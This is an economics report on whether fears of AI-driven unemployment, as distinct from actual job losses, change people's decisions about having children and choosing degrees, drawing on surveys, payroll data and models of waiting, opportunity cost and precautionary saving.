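# How expectations of technological unemployment affect fertility and education choices

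## Expected job loss and actual job loss

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when machines or software replace labour faster than new work appears. John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, called it a "new disease" but "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. Even a temporary phase can cover the years in which a person has to choose a degree or decide whether to have a child. People make both choices long before they know what work there will be, so both expected and actual job loss may affect these choices.

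Josephine Timperman, a 20-year-old student at Miami University in Ohio, changed her major from business analytics to marketing in the spring of 2026. She thought AI could now easily do the basic statistics and coding she was learning, and she wanted to build skills in conversation and critical thinking instead (Gecker and Sanders, 2026, *Meet a 20-year-old student who changed her major to marketing*). She kept analytics as a minor. Similarly, a 32-year-old accountant on a steady salary might put off having a first child for two years because she expects software to take over her job. Like Timperman, she would be changing her plans without having lost any income.

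Timperman's own account is some evidence that a belief about AI caused the change of major. But students change majors all the time, usually for many different reasons, as Courtney Brown of the education nonprofit Lumina told Gecker and Sanders. Timperman might have moved to marketing anyway, and the accountant might be waiting for a bigger flat or for her partner to make up his mind. To measure the effect of the belief, one needs to compare them with similar people who did not hold it.

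Few published cases concern decisions about having children. The closest is an anonymous Reddit post, which Business Today covered in *'Our child won't find work'* (2025). A woman wrote that her husband, who works in finance, had dropped their plans for a child because he believed AI would leave future adults without jobs. The story is unverified. The husband's fear was also about the child's job prospects, not his own, and a person could easily have one of those fears without the other.

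### Terms and a test

A realized loss is a fall in income or employment that has already happened to a person or group. Perceived job-loss risk is the probability a person gives to losing their job within a stated period. Expected loss is that probability multiplied by what losing the job would cost, so a one-in-five chance of losing $30,000 in wages is an expected loss of $6,000. Perceived economic uncertainty is how unsure people feel about future work and income, and it can change independently of expected loss. Someone who is certain they will soon be out of work has a large expected loss but little uncertainty about it. A graduate who could end up with a very high income or almost none may expect an ordinary income on average and still be very uncertain. The unemployment rate does not measure expected loss or perceived uncertainty.

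Surveys about children often don't separate expected job loss from actual job loss. *全球多数青年有婚育理想，为何年近40才生儿育女？* (2026), a summary of a United Nations report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, says that more than 70% of young people worldwide called economic insecurity a barrier to having children. The report adds that the spread of AI makes future employment less certain. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, likewise lists financial security, stable employment and housing as the obstacles people name most often. A respondent who ticks "economic insecurity" may have lost a job, fear losing one, or be unsure about the coming year. These answers are also stated reasons, which are weaker evidence than observed choices.

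Intentions can differ from behaviour, just as expected job loss can differ from actual job loss. A fertility intention is a stated plan to have, or not have, a child within a given time, and people revise such plans or fail to carry them out. The gap is narrower for education choices, because a student can act on a change of mind within weeks. In October 2025, 16% of enrolled US students told the polling firm Gallup that they had already changed field because of AI. They were reporting something they had done, although the poll relied on their own account of why they did it.

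Birth rates can fall because people postpone having children or because they have fewer. The usual measure, the total fertility rate, is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through one year's birth rates at every age. If every couple in a country waited an extra year and then had the family they had planned, the rate would drop for a while and recover, and no family would be smaller. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, therefore follow women born in the same years through their lives. They find that later generations have had fewer children in total and that more women have had none, which delay alone cannot explain. They attribute most of this to a long shift in priorities away from parenthood, and less to the costs or policies of any particular period. Birth rates were falling in almost all high-income countries well before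 generative AI, so a low birth rate in 2026 is not in itself a sign of fear about AI.

Evidence that expected job loss affects fertility or education choices should meet three conditions. First, someone measured people's beliefs about future work or shifted them, for instance by giving a forecast to randomly chosen people. Second, those people's income and employment had not yet changed. Third, a real choice followed, such as an enrolment, a change of course, a pregnancy or a birth. Evidence that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful, but it supports a narrower claim. A survey of fears meets only the first. A fall in births after factories close may meet the third, but it fails the second, because lost wages alone could explain it.

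### What workers expect

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked each respondent for the probability, from 0 to 100%, of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used generative AI at work, and 18% among those who did not.

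Answers varied widely around the averages. Among workers who did not use AI on the job, 53% put the risk of losing their jobs below 5%, but a minority gave much higher estimates, which raised the mean to 18%. Among users, 40% answered below 5% and about 10% answered above 50%, including a few who were sure they would lose their jobs. If fear of AI changes decisions about children or training, the effect would probably appear among the most worried people, and a study that only compares averages could miss it.

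Hartley and colleagues also changed whom they asked between waves. They left the question out of the first wave, put it only to people who used AI at work in the next four, and did not ask everyone who had heard of generative AI until March 2026. The 18% for non-users and the overall 20% therefore come from a single month, and they can't show whether the average worker has grown more afraid.

Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% figure with the chance workers give to losing a job for any reason, and conclude that the perceived risk from AI alone is about as large as the total. The comparison is loose, because they put the all-cause figure at 13% over a year in one place and at 16 to 18% in another, and the 20% covers two years, over which the risk will naturally be larger. It is safe to say that many workers see AI as a serious threat to their jobs in the near future. The survey question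 does not cover how long respondents think they would be out of work or what their next job would pay, and both would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether they can afford a child.

Workers seem to form these beliefs partly by using the technology. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, using AI for ten more hours a week was associated with a perceived risk 3.2 percentage points higher. The more fearful users were less likely to use AI for writing (34%, against 49% of the less fearful) and more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people come to see AI as a possible replacement when they watch it do the core of their job, and as a help when they use it to polish a draft. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear for their jobs have good reason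 to use AI more.

Expectations of job loss can affect behavior even if they turn out to be wrong. Hartley and colleagues point to earlier research, including Stephens (2004) and Hendren (2017), in which workers who expected to lose their jobs changed their spending before any loss occurred. The decision to have a child or get a degree is harder to reverse than a change in spending, so people have to reason differently about when to act.

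### What has happened to jobs so far

To compare these fears with what happened, Hartley and colleagues had to separate the effect of AI from other influences on the job market after 2022, such as rising interest rates. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups that are more and less exposed to a new development. Suppose job postings fell by 10% for bookkeepers and 7% for roofers after ChatGPT appeared. Chatbots can do little of a roofer's work, so the 7% drop probably reflects the wider economy, and only the remaining 3 percentage points might be due to AI.

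Instead of two groups, the actual study has some 85 groups of occupations, each with its own dose of AI exposure. The equation is

yₒₜ = αₒ + δₜ + β(Dₒ × Postₜ) + εₒₜ

Here yₒₜ is the outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the logarithm of job postings. αₒ accounts for permanent differences between occupations, and δₜ accounts for shocks common to all occupations in a given month. Dₒ is the occupation's exposure, Postₜ equals 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before, and εₒₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, is the additional change in the outcome after ChatGPT's release for each unit of exposure. It measures the effect of AI only if occupations at every level of exposure would otherwise have followed the same path.

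Hartley and colleagues mainly use an exposure score that Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published in 2024. It is based on written descriptions of the tasks in each occupation and measures whether a language model, with some additional software, could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A high score means that AI could do or speed up much of the work, but it is not a forecast of job loss, because workers who finish tasks faster may be more valuable to employers.

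No estimate in the main analysis was statistically significant. Where predicted use of AI was ten percentage points higher, postings fell by a further 2.7% (standard error 2.7), and the monthly share of workers who moved from a job into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points (standard error 0.12). Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out" and that their estimates exclude anything like mass displacement. The second claim is fair, but the estimates are also compatible with effects that workers would notice, including an 8% relative fall in postings and a rise of 0.37 points in the monthly rate of moving into unemployment, which would be an increase of a third from about 1.1%.

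Two further points weaken the contrast between expected and actual job loss. First, the postings data end in February 2025 and the data on separations (exits from jobs) end in November 2025. Many respondents were surveyed in March 2026 about the following two years, so their forecasts could still come true. Second, the result for postings depends on the exposure score. When Hartley and colleagues switched to a score from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, they found a statistically significant 11% relative fall in postings for every ten points of predicted use. They distrust this result because Anthropic bases its score largely on what people actually use AI for, and firms may push AI hardest where they were already cutting costs. This is a reasonable ground for doubting the 11% figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is zero.

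Payroll records show a worse outcome for young workers in exposed jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure. After November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In the data to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

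These results conflict less than they appear to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap to firms hiring fewer young people, and find no sign that firms were letting more of their existing young workers go. People who never get a first job do not appear among the job exits that Hartley and colleagues counted. Workers aged 22 to 25 also make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so even a steep fall in their employment barely changes a figure for workers of all ages. Reduced hiring should have some effect on job postings, but the postings series ended sixteen months before the payroll series.

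Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and the 19% shortfall does not measure AI's effect. Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates, and adjusting for this reduces the shortfall between the most and least exposed occupations from about 18% to 9% in one sample, and from 19% to a statistically insignificant 6% in another. If something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjusted figures are better. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

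AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT came out, according to 2026 work by Frank and colleagues that Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss. Exposed occupations also boomed relative to others during the pandemic and then fell back, so about 13 points of their roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020 only reversed the boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points at ADP's client firms but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points.

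Other research on actual effects is also mixed, and researchers sometimes cite the same study for both sides. Hartley and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims, by Hyman and colleagues, as agreeing with their finding of little effect on layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite it as suggestive evidence that AI-exposed workers with college degrees in the state were losing jobs at a higher rate. They can both be right, because a rise in one group may be too small to show in the total. The evidence so far best supports the view that AI has not caused widespread job loss in the United States, but that young people trying to enter exposed white-collar occupations have fared distinctly worse, and that AI is probably one of several causes.

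### Losses among people slightly older

This complicates the case of the student who changes degree. Timperman had lost nothing when she switched, so she seems to meet the second part of the test. But students can see how recent graduates are doing. Gecker and Sanders also spoke to Ben Aybar, a University of Chicago computer science graduate who applied for about 50 jobs and did not get a single interview. Ava Lawless, a data science student at the University of Virginia, told them that she kept seeing gloomy job reports and was thinking of switching to studio art. A student in her position may be acting on a forecast of what AI will do by the time she graduates, or she may equally be responding to losses that last year's graduates have already suffered.

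Students have always had reason to avoid fields where recent graduates cannot find work, with or without predictions about AI. To isolate the effect of a forecast, a researcher has to compare students who face the same job market but expect different things from AI, or randomly change some students' expectations without changing the job market. The researcher also has to check that income was stable for both the student and people two or three years ahead of her.

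If students avoid exposed fields because they fear AI, fewer young people will eventually apply for jobs in those fields, which will also reduce youth employment in exposed occupations. So far this can explain only a small part of the gap in the payroll figures, because most students who changed their field of study after ChatGPT's release have had little time to graduate. This explanation will be harder to dismiss in later data.

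The accountant, by contrast, has few colleagues her own age who have visibly lost work to AI. Among workers aged 31 to 34, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was only 1.4 points behind employment in the least exposed, well within the margin of error. If fear about her job leads her to wait, it is more likely to be fear of job losses that have not happened yet.

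## Why an expected loss can change a decision today

An accountant who fears losing her job still earns her full salary, so she can afford a child as easily this year as last. But she may have good reason to wait if she will soon find out whether her job is safe, because having a child is irreversible and she can make a better decision once she knows.

Births fell steeply in Central and Eastern Europe after communism collapsed, and the standard economic theory of family size, which goes back to Gary Becker, did not fit the evidence. It predicts that parents who have fewer children because children have become more expensive will spend more on each one, especially on schooling. But schooling fell too in most of these countries, as Bhaumik and Nugent (2005) point out in *Does Economic Uncertainty Affect the Decision to Bear Children?* In Ranjan's (1999) model, from *Fertility behaviour under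 income uncertainty*, people who are unsure of their future income put off both having children and investing in them until the uncertainty eases, so births drop temporarily.

The reasoning comes from the study of business investment. A firm that has built a machine tool cannot turn it back into money, so it has to decide when to build as well as whether to build. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) showed that a firm should commit now only if the loss from delay exceeds the probability that next year's news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. The value of waiting is the gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known.

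### A worked example

Suppose a child is worth 100 to a couple if the job lasts and −60 if they lose it. The units are arbitrary, and the negative number means that without the job they would rather not have had a child at that point. Waiting a year costs them 10% of the value, but by then they will know whether the job is safe. If it is gone, they do not have the child and end up with 0. With p as the probability of losing the job, the two choices are worth:

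Having the child now: 100(1 − p) − 60p

Waiting a year: 90(1 − p)

At a 20% risk, acting now gives 68 and waiting gives 72, so the couple should wait. At a 10% risk, acting now gives 84 and waiting gives 81, so they should act now. Waiting becomes the better choice when the risk exceeds one in seven, or about 14%.

Waiting is also the better choice under Bernanke's rule. At a 20% risk of job loss, there is an 80% chance that the job survives and waiting leaves the couple 10 worse off, an expected loss of 8. If the job is lost, waiting leaves them 60 better off, an expected gain of 12. On average they gain 4 by waiting, which is the difference between 72 and 68.

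Suppose instead that the couple knew for certain that a child would be worth 68 to them. Waiting would reduce that to 61.2, so they should have the child at once. Since the expected value is the same as before, an expected loss cannot by itself explain the delay. In the earlier case, the couple wait because the outcome is uncertain and they will soon learn it. They don't need to dislike risk, since Bernanke's result holds even for people who enjoy a gamble.

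A larger possible gain does not make the couple less cautious. If a child were worth 150 with the job secure, and a year's delay still reduced that value by 10, having the child now would be worth 108 and waiting 112, so waiting would still be better by 4. But if the bad outcome were −90 instead of −60, the advantage of waiting would grow from 4 to 10. Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, calls this Bernanke's "bad news principle". A forecast that AI will either make the accountant rich or put her out of work could therefore delay a child as much as a forecast that it will either leave her salary unchanged or put her out of work.

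Older couples lose more by waiting. For a couple in their late thirties, waiting a year might reduce the value of having a child by 30% instead of 10%, since they may no longer be able to conceive. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the risk of losing the job is above one in three. The same fear of AI could therefore lead a 28-year-old to postpone having a child without changing a 39-year-old's decision.

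### When the doubt lasts

Waiting a year helps only if the couple learns more about the risk in that time. Otherwise, the couple facing a 20% risk would be a year older and just as unsure, with a choice worth 61.2 instead of 68. Bernanke makes the same point about firms, arguing that uncertainty that will not shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision". A worker at a factory under threat of closure may know within months whether it will close, but an accountant could go through all their fertile years without knowing whether software will replace accountants.

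Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose each year has some chance of settling the question and otherwise leaves the couple as uncertain as before. At a 20% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an answer is at least 63%. At a 40% risk, that chance only has to be about 17%, because a mistake is more likely and acting now is worth less. If people expect the doubt about AI to last many years, Ranjan's mechanism should mainly affect those who think they are in serious danger of losing their jobs, a minority in the survey by Hartley and colleagues.

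If the risk is above 62.5%, the couple in the example would expect to lose more than they gain by having the child now. They will wait if they expect to learn soon whether the loss will happen, but if they never find out, they will have no child. Among people who see the highest risk, lasting uncertainty could therefore reduce the total number of children and increase childlessness, as well as delay births.

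A piece of news changes people's estimate of a risk more when they have little earlier evidence about it. Bernanke describes an investor who judges the odds by the marbles in an urn and adds one marble after each period, white for good news and black for bad. With four white marbles and one black, a single piece of bad news raises the estimated risk from 20% to 33%. With 80 white and 20 black, it raises the estimate from 20% to only 20.8%. Generative AI is new enough that many people's beliefs about it probably rest on little evidence. They therefore have more reason to wait for news than they would with a familiar risk such as an ordinary recession, provided the news could change their decision.

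The husband in the Reddit post feared instead that his child would grow up to find no work. He would learn almost nothing about the job market twenty years later by waiting a year or two. His belief makes having a child less attractive at any date, so in theory it should lead him to give up on having one, as the post says he did, rather than postpone it.

### What a parent's time costs

Raising a child takes time as well as money. The opportunity cost of a choice is what a person gives up by making it, and for a parent this includes the wages lost while caring for a child. If an accountant would have earned $60,000, a year at home costs her that much, but if her pay has dropped to $40,000, it costs her $40,000. Lower wages therefore reduce this part of the cost of having a child, which pushes births up.

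Ward and Butz (1978), in *Completed Fertility and Its Timing*, applied this idea to births in the United States after the Second World War. They estimated that couples timed births to avoid periods when they expected women's wages to be high. Most of the effect of income and women's wages on births came from couples' expected future earnings. Ward and Butz used national figures by age and year, so their result is weak evidence about what any particular couple believed. But it shows how expectations could raise births during a slump.

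A lower wage also makes the family poorer, and poorer families can afford fewer children. Economists call this the income effect. They call the effect of giving up less pay to care for a child the substitution effect. The balance between them depends partly on whose wage falls. If a father who does little of the childcare expects to lose his job, the family expects to lose income but save little on the cost of care. If the mother does most of the care and expects to lose hers, the two effects work in opposite directions.

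In *The Emergence of Countercyclical U.S. Fertility*, Butz and Ward (1977) used this difference between men's and women's earnings to explain why American births had begun to rise in downturns and fall in booms. They expected the pattern to continue, but Sommer, an economist at the Federal Reserve, later found that US birth rates rose and fell with the economy between 1975 and 2008. In *The Missing Factor*, Macunovich (1993) kept women's wages central to the theory but argued that the size of their effect varies with men's relative income. A single rule is therefore unlikely to hold for all couples and periods.

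The timing of the loss also matters, because the substitution effect can delay births before an expected loss and bring them forward after it. If the accountant earns $60,000 now and expects to earn $40,000 in two years, a year at home will cost her $20,000 less then than now. This gives her a reason to postpone, in addition to the value of waiting. Once her pay has fallen, the same effect favours having the child straight away, especially if she expects her pay to recover. *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing* (Costanzo, 2025) presents this argument alongside Ranjan's, and in its simulations changes in opportunity cost shift births far more than uncertainty does.

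But a child born today will still need care after the accountant's wage has dropped, so the expected drop also reduces the total cost of having a child now. She might want to start having children later and still want more of them than if her career had looked secure.

### Probability and uncertainty

Bhaumik and Nugent think Ranjan's conclusion that uncertainty delays births holds only if the money a couple saves by not having a child matters more than the fall in the opportunity cost of their time. They expect this to be the case when uncertainty is low. When job prospects are already bad, they expect the lower opportunity cost to matter more, making births more likely again.

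The probability of unemployment is different from uncertainty about it, which is greatest somewhere between being sure of keeping the job and being sure of losing it. If only opportunity cost mattered, births would rise steadily as unemployment became more likely. If the value of waiting mattered most, births would fall at first and then recover as people became sure of losing their jobs, in a U-shaped curve. Researchers cannot distinguish these patterns with a yes-or-no survey question about whether people are worried.

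However, births can recover at high risk only among people who would still want a child without the job, perhaps because a partner earns enough, the state pays generous benefits, or the lost wages would have been small. Certainty alone would not lead the couple in the worked example to have a child, because a child would be worth −60 to them if they were sure of losing the job. In a country where one lost salary makes a family poor, births might keep falling as the risk rises.

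An earlier paper by the same economists, *Does Economic Uncertainty Have an Impact on Decisions to Bear Children?* (Bhaumik and Nugent, 2002), simulates a parent who chooses how many children to have, given some probability of staying in work. As that probability declines, the best number of children for low-wage parents also changes direction, falling, then rising, then falling again. For high-wage parents it falls throughout. However, the model multiplies the parent's working time by the probability of employment, so it treats a parent with a 60% chance of work like one who is certain to work 60% of the hours. In this report's terms, it models expected loss but not perceived economic uncertainty.

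### Saving before having a child

Precautionary saving is money people put aside because their future income has become less certain, even if they expect the same income on average. *Economic Uncertainty and Fertility* (Gozgor, Bilgin and Rangazas, 2021) traces the theory to Leland (1968) and Sandmo (1970). The theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth more to people when they have little to spend, and that its value rises faster the further their spending falls.

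Suppose one household is sure of spending $50,000 next year, while another has an equal chance of spending $30,000 or $70,000. Economists often assume that the worth of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending. On that assumption, an extra dollar next year is worth 19% more on average to the second household (the average of 1/30,000 and 1/70,000, divided by 1/50,000), so that household has more reason to save now. It can save by spending less on itself, working more, or putting off a child, who would cost money and reduce the time available for paid work.

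Precautionary saving can lead people to delay having children even when they don't expect the uncertainty to resolve soon. A couple who expect to be unsure about AI for twenty years gain nothing by waiting for an answer, but they can still spend three years building up savings before they have a child. Precautionary saving is therefore a better candidate than Ranjan's mechanism for explaining delay when uncertainty is long-lasting.

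Sommer (2014), in *Fertility Choice in a Life Cycle Model with Idiosyncratic Uninsurable Earnings Risk*, models how households decide how much to work, save and spend, whether to have another child, and how much time and money to devote to each child. Households face lasting wage shocks that they cannot insure against and a risk of infertility that rises with age. When earnings risk is high, young households work and save first and postpone having children. Some then become infertile before they have had all the children they planned, so they end up with smaller families.

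An increase in earnings risk reduces births more when the risk is already high. Sommer measures this risk by the standard deviation of lasting shocks to earnings. Raising it from about 1% to 12% reduced births per household from 2.6 to 2.4. Raising it from 12% to 21% reduced them from 2.4 to 1.9, delayed the first birth by about three years, and raised the average age at the second birth from 23 to 30. Sommer estimates that the increase in earnings risk in the United States between the 1970s and the 1990s could account for about half of the fall in births over that period.

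These large effects on births reflect realized losses as well as fear. Sommer compares economies in which people live their whole lives at one level of risk and know what it is, and households in the riskier economy also suffer larger shocks. A sudden worry about AI among people whose earnings have not yet changed might have a much smaller effect.

Gozgor and colleagues argue that greater uncertainty has a clearer effect on births than lower wages, because lower wages have opposing income and substitution effects while uncertainty only reduces births. Their estimates for 126 countries also point to this reduction. But in places without pensions or insurance, uncertainty may lead parents to want more children, because grown children can support them. Bhaumik and Nugent discuss this older argument, which they attribute to Leibenstein and Cain. It should apply less in rich countries, where most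 old people do not live on their children's wages.

### What a degree is worth

Education affects the decision to have children through both a woman's pay and her job security. A better-paid mother gives up more pay when she stops work, which should lower births. But if her degree makes it easier to find another job, she has less to fear from losing her current one and less reason to delay having children. Sommer adds that women may study longer to protect themselves against unstable earnings, and have children later as a result. Fear of job loss could delay births in this way.

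That raises the question of how much protection a degree gives. A simple formula for its value is

V = w / (r + δ)

Here w is the yearly wage premium, the extra pay a graduate earns because of the degree. The discount rate, r, measures how much less people value money next year than money now, and δ is the yearly chance that the skill becomes obsolete. r and δ are added together because both reduce what a dollar of extra pay in ten years is worth today. The graduate has to wait for it, and by then the skill may have lost its value.

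With an annual premium of $20,000 and a discount rate of 5%, the degree is worth $400,000. If the student comes to believe that the skill has a 5% chance of becoming obsolete each year, the value falls to $200,000. Even a 1% annual chance would reduce the original value by a sixth. The change in the student's belief is enough to lower the value, even if no graduate has lost a job.

The formula assumes the premium lasts forever unless the skill becomes obsolete. Over a 40-year career, the premium is worth about $346,000 without the added risk and $196,000 with it, a fall of 43% instead of 50%. If the degree costs $250,000 in fees and lost wages, the added risk still turns a good investment into a bad one.

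### Compared with what?

AI may also threaten the career a student would have without the degree. In a simple example, the career with the degree pays $30,000 a year more than a basic job that anyone could fall back on, and the career without it pays $10,000 more. With no risk of obsolescence, the degree adds $400,000 over the alternative, as before. If both careers face a 5% yearly risk of obsolescence, it adds $200,000. If only the graduate career faces that risk, it adds $100,000, and if only the other career does, it adds $500,000.

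A belief that AI will destroy jobs can make a degree more or less attractive, depending on which jobs a person thinks are in danger. Someone who expects AI to replace office clerks but spare engineers has more reason to study engineering. If a student is choosing between two degrees of the same length and cost, an equal risk to both reduces the difference in their value but does not change which is better. General pessimism about AI should therefore not make her switch, although she might if she believes one degree is in more danger than the other.

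Lost wages are usually a large part of what a degree costs. If an 18-year-old could get a job at $30,000 a year, four years of study would cost $120,000 in forgone pay. If the chance of finding such a job drops to 60%, the expected cost is $72,000. Fewer entry-level jobs can therefore raise enrolment even if nobody values the degree more than before.

The effect on education choices depends on which entry-level jobs disappear. School leavers who cannot find work give up less pay by studying for a first degree. If new graduates cannot find work, as in the exposed occupations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, a first degree in those fields offers lower expected pay, but graduates also give up less pay by staying on for a master's. Fewer 18-year-olds could therefore enrol in computer science while more of last year's computer science graduates continue studying.

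### General and specific skills

New technology makes some skills worthless sooner than others. In *Skill obsolescence and wage inequality within education groups*, Gould, Moav and Weinberg (2002) distinguish general skills from skills tied to a particular technology. When the technology changes, workers who mainly learned technology-specific skills lose more. Gould and colleagues argue that as such changes become harder to predict, people want more education as a precaution.

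A specific skill might pay more than a broad one but become obsolete sooner. For example, a degree that teaches today's software might add $25,000 a year to earnings with a 10% yearly risk of obsolescence, while a broader degree adds $15,000 with a 2% risk. Under the formula, at a discount rate of 5%, the software degree is worth about $167,000 and the broader one about $214,000. Without the risk of obsolescence, the software degree would be worth more, at $500,000 compared with $300,000.

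Gould and colleagues treat education as the general skill and assume that less-educated workers depend more on a particular technology. Many economists have similarly assumed that graduates adapt better to new technology. Graduates may adapt better because education teaches people to recognise and solve unfamiliar problems, as Theodore Schultz argued in 1975. But *New Technologies and Inequality* (2025) raises the possibility that people who already learn fast are more likely to go to college. If so, graduates would cope well on average, but an extra year of study would not protect a student who learns slowly.

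The assumption is harder to defend for AI, because the occupations most exposed to language models employ more graduates than other occupations do. A degree can be quite specific, and a student who spends four years learning to write routine code may be more tied to one technology than an electrician is. In theory, the better choice is to learn skills that keep their value when the tools change, but the theory provides no way to identify those skills in advance.

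Students can also keep their options open in a way that parents cannot. A broad first year, a second subject or a transferable credit lets them delay part of the commitment while still making progress. Timperman did something like this when she kept analytics as a minor. The value of waiting should therefore affect which courses students take more than whether they enrol, while for prospective parents it affects whether they go ahead with a birth at all.

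The table lists the direction in which each mechanism should push, with everything else held equal.

| Mechanism | Condition | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | The doubt will clear soon | Fewer births now, and fewer in total if couples wait too long |
| Value of waiting | The doubt will last | Little delay at moderate risk; fewer births in total at high risk |
| Opportunity cost of a child | Wages have already fallen | More births now |
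| Opportunity cost of a child | Wages will fall later | Fewer births now, more later |
| Lower expected income | Either partner may lose work | Fewer births |
| Precautionary saving | Future income is less certain | Fewer births now, even if the doubt lasts |
| Children as insurance | Pensions and benefits are weak | More births |
| Skill obsolescence | The degree is more at risk than the alternative | Fewer students on that degree |
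| Skill obsolescence | The alternative is more at risk than the degree | More students on that degree |
| Opportunity cost of study | School leavers find fewer jobs | More students on first degrees |
| Opportunity cost of study | New graduates find fewer jobs | More students on further degrees |
| General and specific skills | Technology changes unpredictably | More students on broad courses, fewer on narrow ones |

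## Births in recessions and perceived uncertainty

Births usually fall when the economy shrinks. This may be because some people lose work, because many more begin to fear that they will, or both. If a recession put one partner out of work in 6 of every 100 couples, and births among those couples halved, total births would fall by 3%. A fall of 8% would mean that couples who still had their full income were also having fewer children.

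Job loss doesn't have one fixed effect on births. Using Danish population registers and a German household survey, Kreyenfeld and Andersson (2014) found that unemployed men had their first and second children later. The pattern for unemployed women was less clear. Couples were more likely to have a third child when either partner was unemployed, which fits the opportunity-cost argument that parents give up less income by having a child when they are out of work.

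Insecure work falls between an actual loss and the fear of one, because a person on a temporary contract may not have lost anything yet. *Economic uncertainty and intentions to remain childless* (Berrington, Kuang and Perelli-Harris, 2024) cites a 2021 meta-analysis of European studies by Alderotti and colleagues as evidence that insecure work often goes with fewer births, and that the link depends on how well a country protects people's incomes. In a study by Modena and colleagues, which *A Natural Experiment on Job Insecurity and Fertility in France* (Clark and Lepinteur, 2020) uses as a benchmark, unemployment lowered the average birth rate by 40% and job instability lowered it by 60%. But people in unstable jobs often earn less, so such figures combine the effects of low pay and worry about the future.

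### Ways of measuring uncertainty

The unemployment rate is the share of the workforce that is looking for a job. It reflects jobs already lost, and employers usually cut staff some time after business turns down. A researcher who compares births with unemployment may therefore miss an earlier response to the fear of losing work.

Consumer confidence is a closer measure of what people believe. The US index comes from a monthly survey with five questions. *Is Fertility a Leading Economic Indicator?* (Buckles, Hungerman and Lugauer, 2018) describes them as covering business conditions, jobs and family income. Some questions are about the present and some about the future, so the index falls both when people have lost income and when they expect to.

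Other indices use text. The Economic Policy Uncertainty Index draws largely on newspaper articles that mention the economy, policy and uncertainty together. The World Uncertainty Index counts how often the word "uncertainty" appears in country reports by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, relative to the reports' length. Both reflect what journalists or analysts wrote about, but a couple deciding whether to have a child may never have read those articles or reports.

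Survey questions about a person's own job or finances measure perceived economic uncertainty most directly. But pessimists may differ from optimists in other ways that affect births, such as their health, their relationship or how much they already wanted children, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of uncertainty.

### Birth rates and uncertainty indices

Comolli (2017) compared birth rates in 32 Western countries between 2000 and 2013 with unemployment, consumer confidence, policy uncertainty and interest rates on government debt, which tend to rise when investors doubt a country's finances. In a summary for the online magazine N-IUSSP, she reports that births in six Southern European countries fell about as much after a one-point rise in these interest rates as after a one-point rise in unemployment. Across the wider sample, birth rates were lower when policy uncertainty was higher,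 even with unemployment held constant.

The second result is more useful because it suggests that unemployment figures miss part of what lowers birth rates. But controlling for unemployment doesn't account for losses among people who kept their jobs. During the debt crisis, Southern European governments cut public pay and benefits, which made many of these people poorer. Those cuts could have lowered birth rates even if fear about the future had no effect. A one-point rise in interest rates also isn't comparable to a one-point rise in unemployment, so similar effects per point don't show that the two mattered equally.

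National figures from the same years varied more than the summary implies. According to *Certainty of meeting fertility intentions declines in Europe during the 'Great Recession'* (Testa and Basten, 2014), birth rates were rising almost everywhere in the European Union in 2008 but had stalled or begun to fall in most member states by 2010. Latvia, whose economy shrank massively, had the steepest fall. But in Portugal, one of the countries the debt crisis hit hardest, the rate rose modestly in 2010.

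Gozgor and colleagues used the World Uncertainty Index to study fertility in 126 countries between 1996 and 2017. They related each country's total fertility rate to the previous year's uncertainty, fertility, income per head and schooling, controlling for permanent differences between countries and for shocks common to all countries in a year. An advantage of the index is that births can hardly affect it, whereas they can affect personal measures of uncertainty because having a child often makes a woman's career less certain.

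Higher uncertainty went with lower fertility, especially in rich countries. Gozgor and colleagues put the effect at 0.33 fewer children per woman for a one-standard-deviation rise in the index, a size that countries often experience. By comparison, the US rate fell by 0.50 in the sixteen years after 2007, from 2.12 to 1.62 (Badolato, Hayford and Guzzo, 2025, *Multiple dimensions of uncertainty in fertility goals*). The estimate implies that a typical rise in uncertainty would cause a fall two thirds as large within a year.

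The figure is probably a hundred times too large. Gozgor and colleagues say in a footnote that they multiplied their coefficients by 100 to make them easier to read, but their calculation seems to use the multiplied coefficient of about −0.4. With the original coefficient, the effect is only about 0.003 children per woman in the first year. It would grow if uncertainty stayed high, because each year's fertility rate in the model depends on the previous year's.

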